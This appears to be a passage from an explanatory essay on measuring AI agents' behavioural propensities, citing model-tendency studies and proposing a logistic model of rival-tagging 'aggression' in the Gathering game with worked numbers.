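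Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on six families of language models and four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and adding measures of ability improved the predictions. The question about different tasks calls for this kind of evidence. But the researchers had deliberately pushed the models' tendencies up or down, so the result shows that their method can detect an induced tendency, which is easier than showing that a model has stable tendencies of its own.

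*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a common set of propensities for all tasks, because measures invented separately for each problem produce profiles that can't be compared. Beam use is one such measure, since it applies only to games with a beam.

A version for Gathering could use only one side of the curve. Let g be the number of apples a player would gain by tagging its rival at a given moment, and let

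chance of tagging = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(g − θ))).

Here θ is the gain at which the player tags half the time, and s sets how sharply it responds to larger gains. The experimenter would estimate both on one map and use them to predict the player's behavior on another. With the invented numbers from the worked calculation, a tag gains about 2.2 apples on a map with 25 apple sites and a respawn time of 40. A player with θ = 1 and s = 1 should then take 77% of its chances to tag on that map. If it took 20%, its behavior on the first map would be a poor guide to a general tendency.

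The sign of θ would also bring "aggressive" closer to its everyday meaning. A player with θ at or above zero usually tags only when tagging brings it more apples, so seeking apples is enough to explain its behavior. On the richest map in the calculation, where the respawn time is 10, an attacker gets 4 fewer apples for each tag. A player that took half its opportunities to tag there would have a θ of −4 and would be giving up food to remove a rival. If more training on rich maps made the tagging disappear, it was probably a leftover habit or a mistake. If the tagging persisted after thorough training, including against partners that never fire, seeking apples could not fully explain it.
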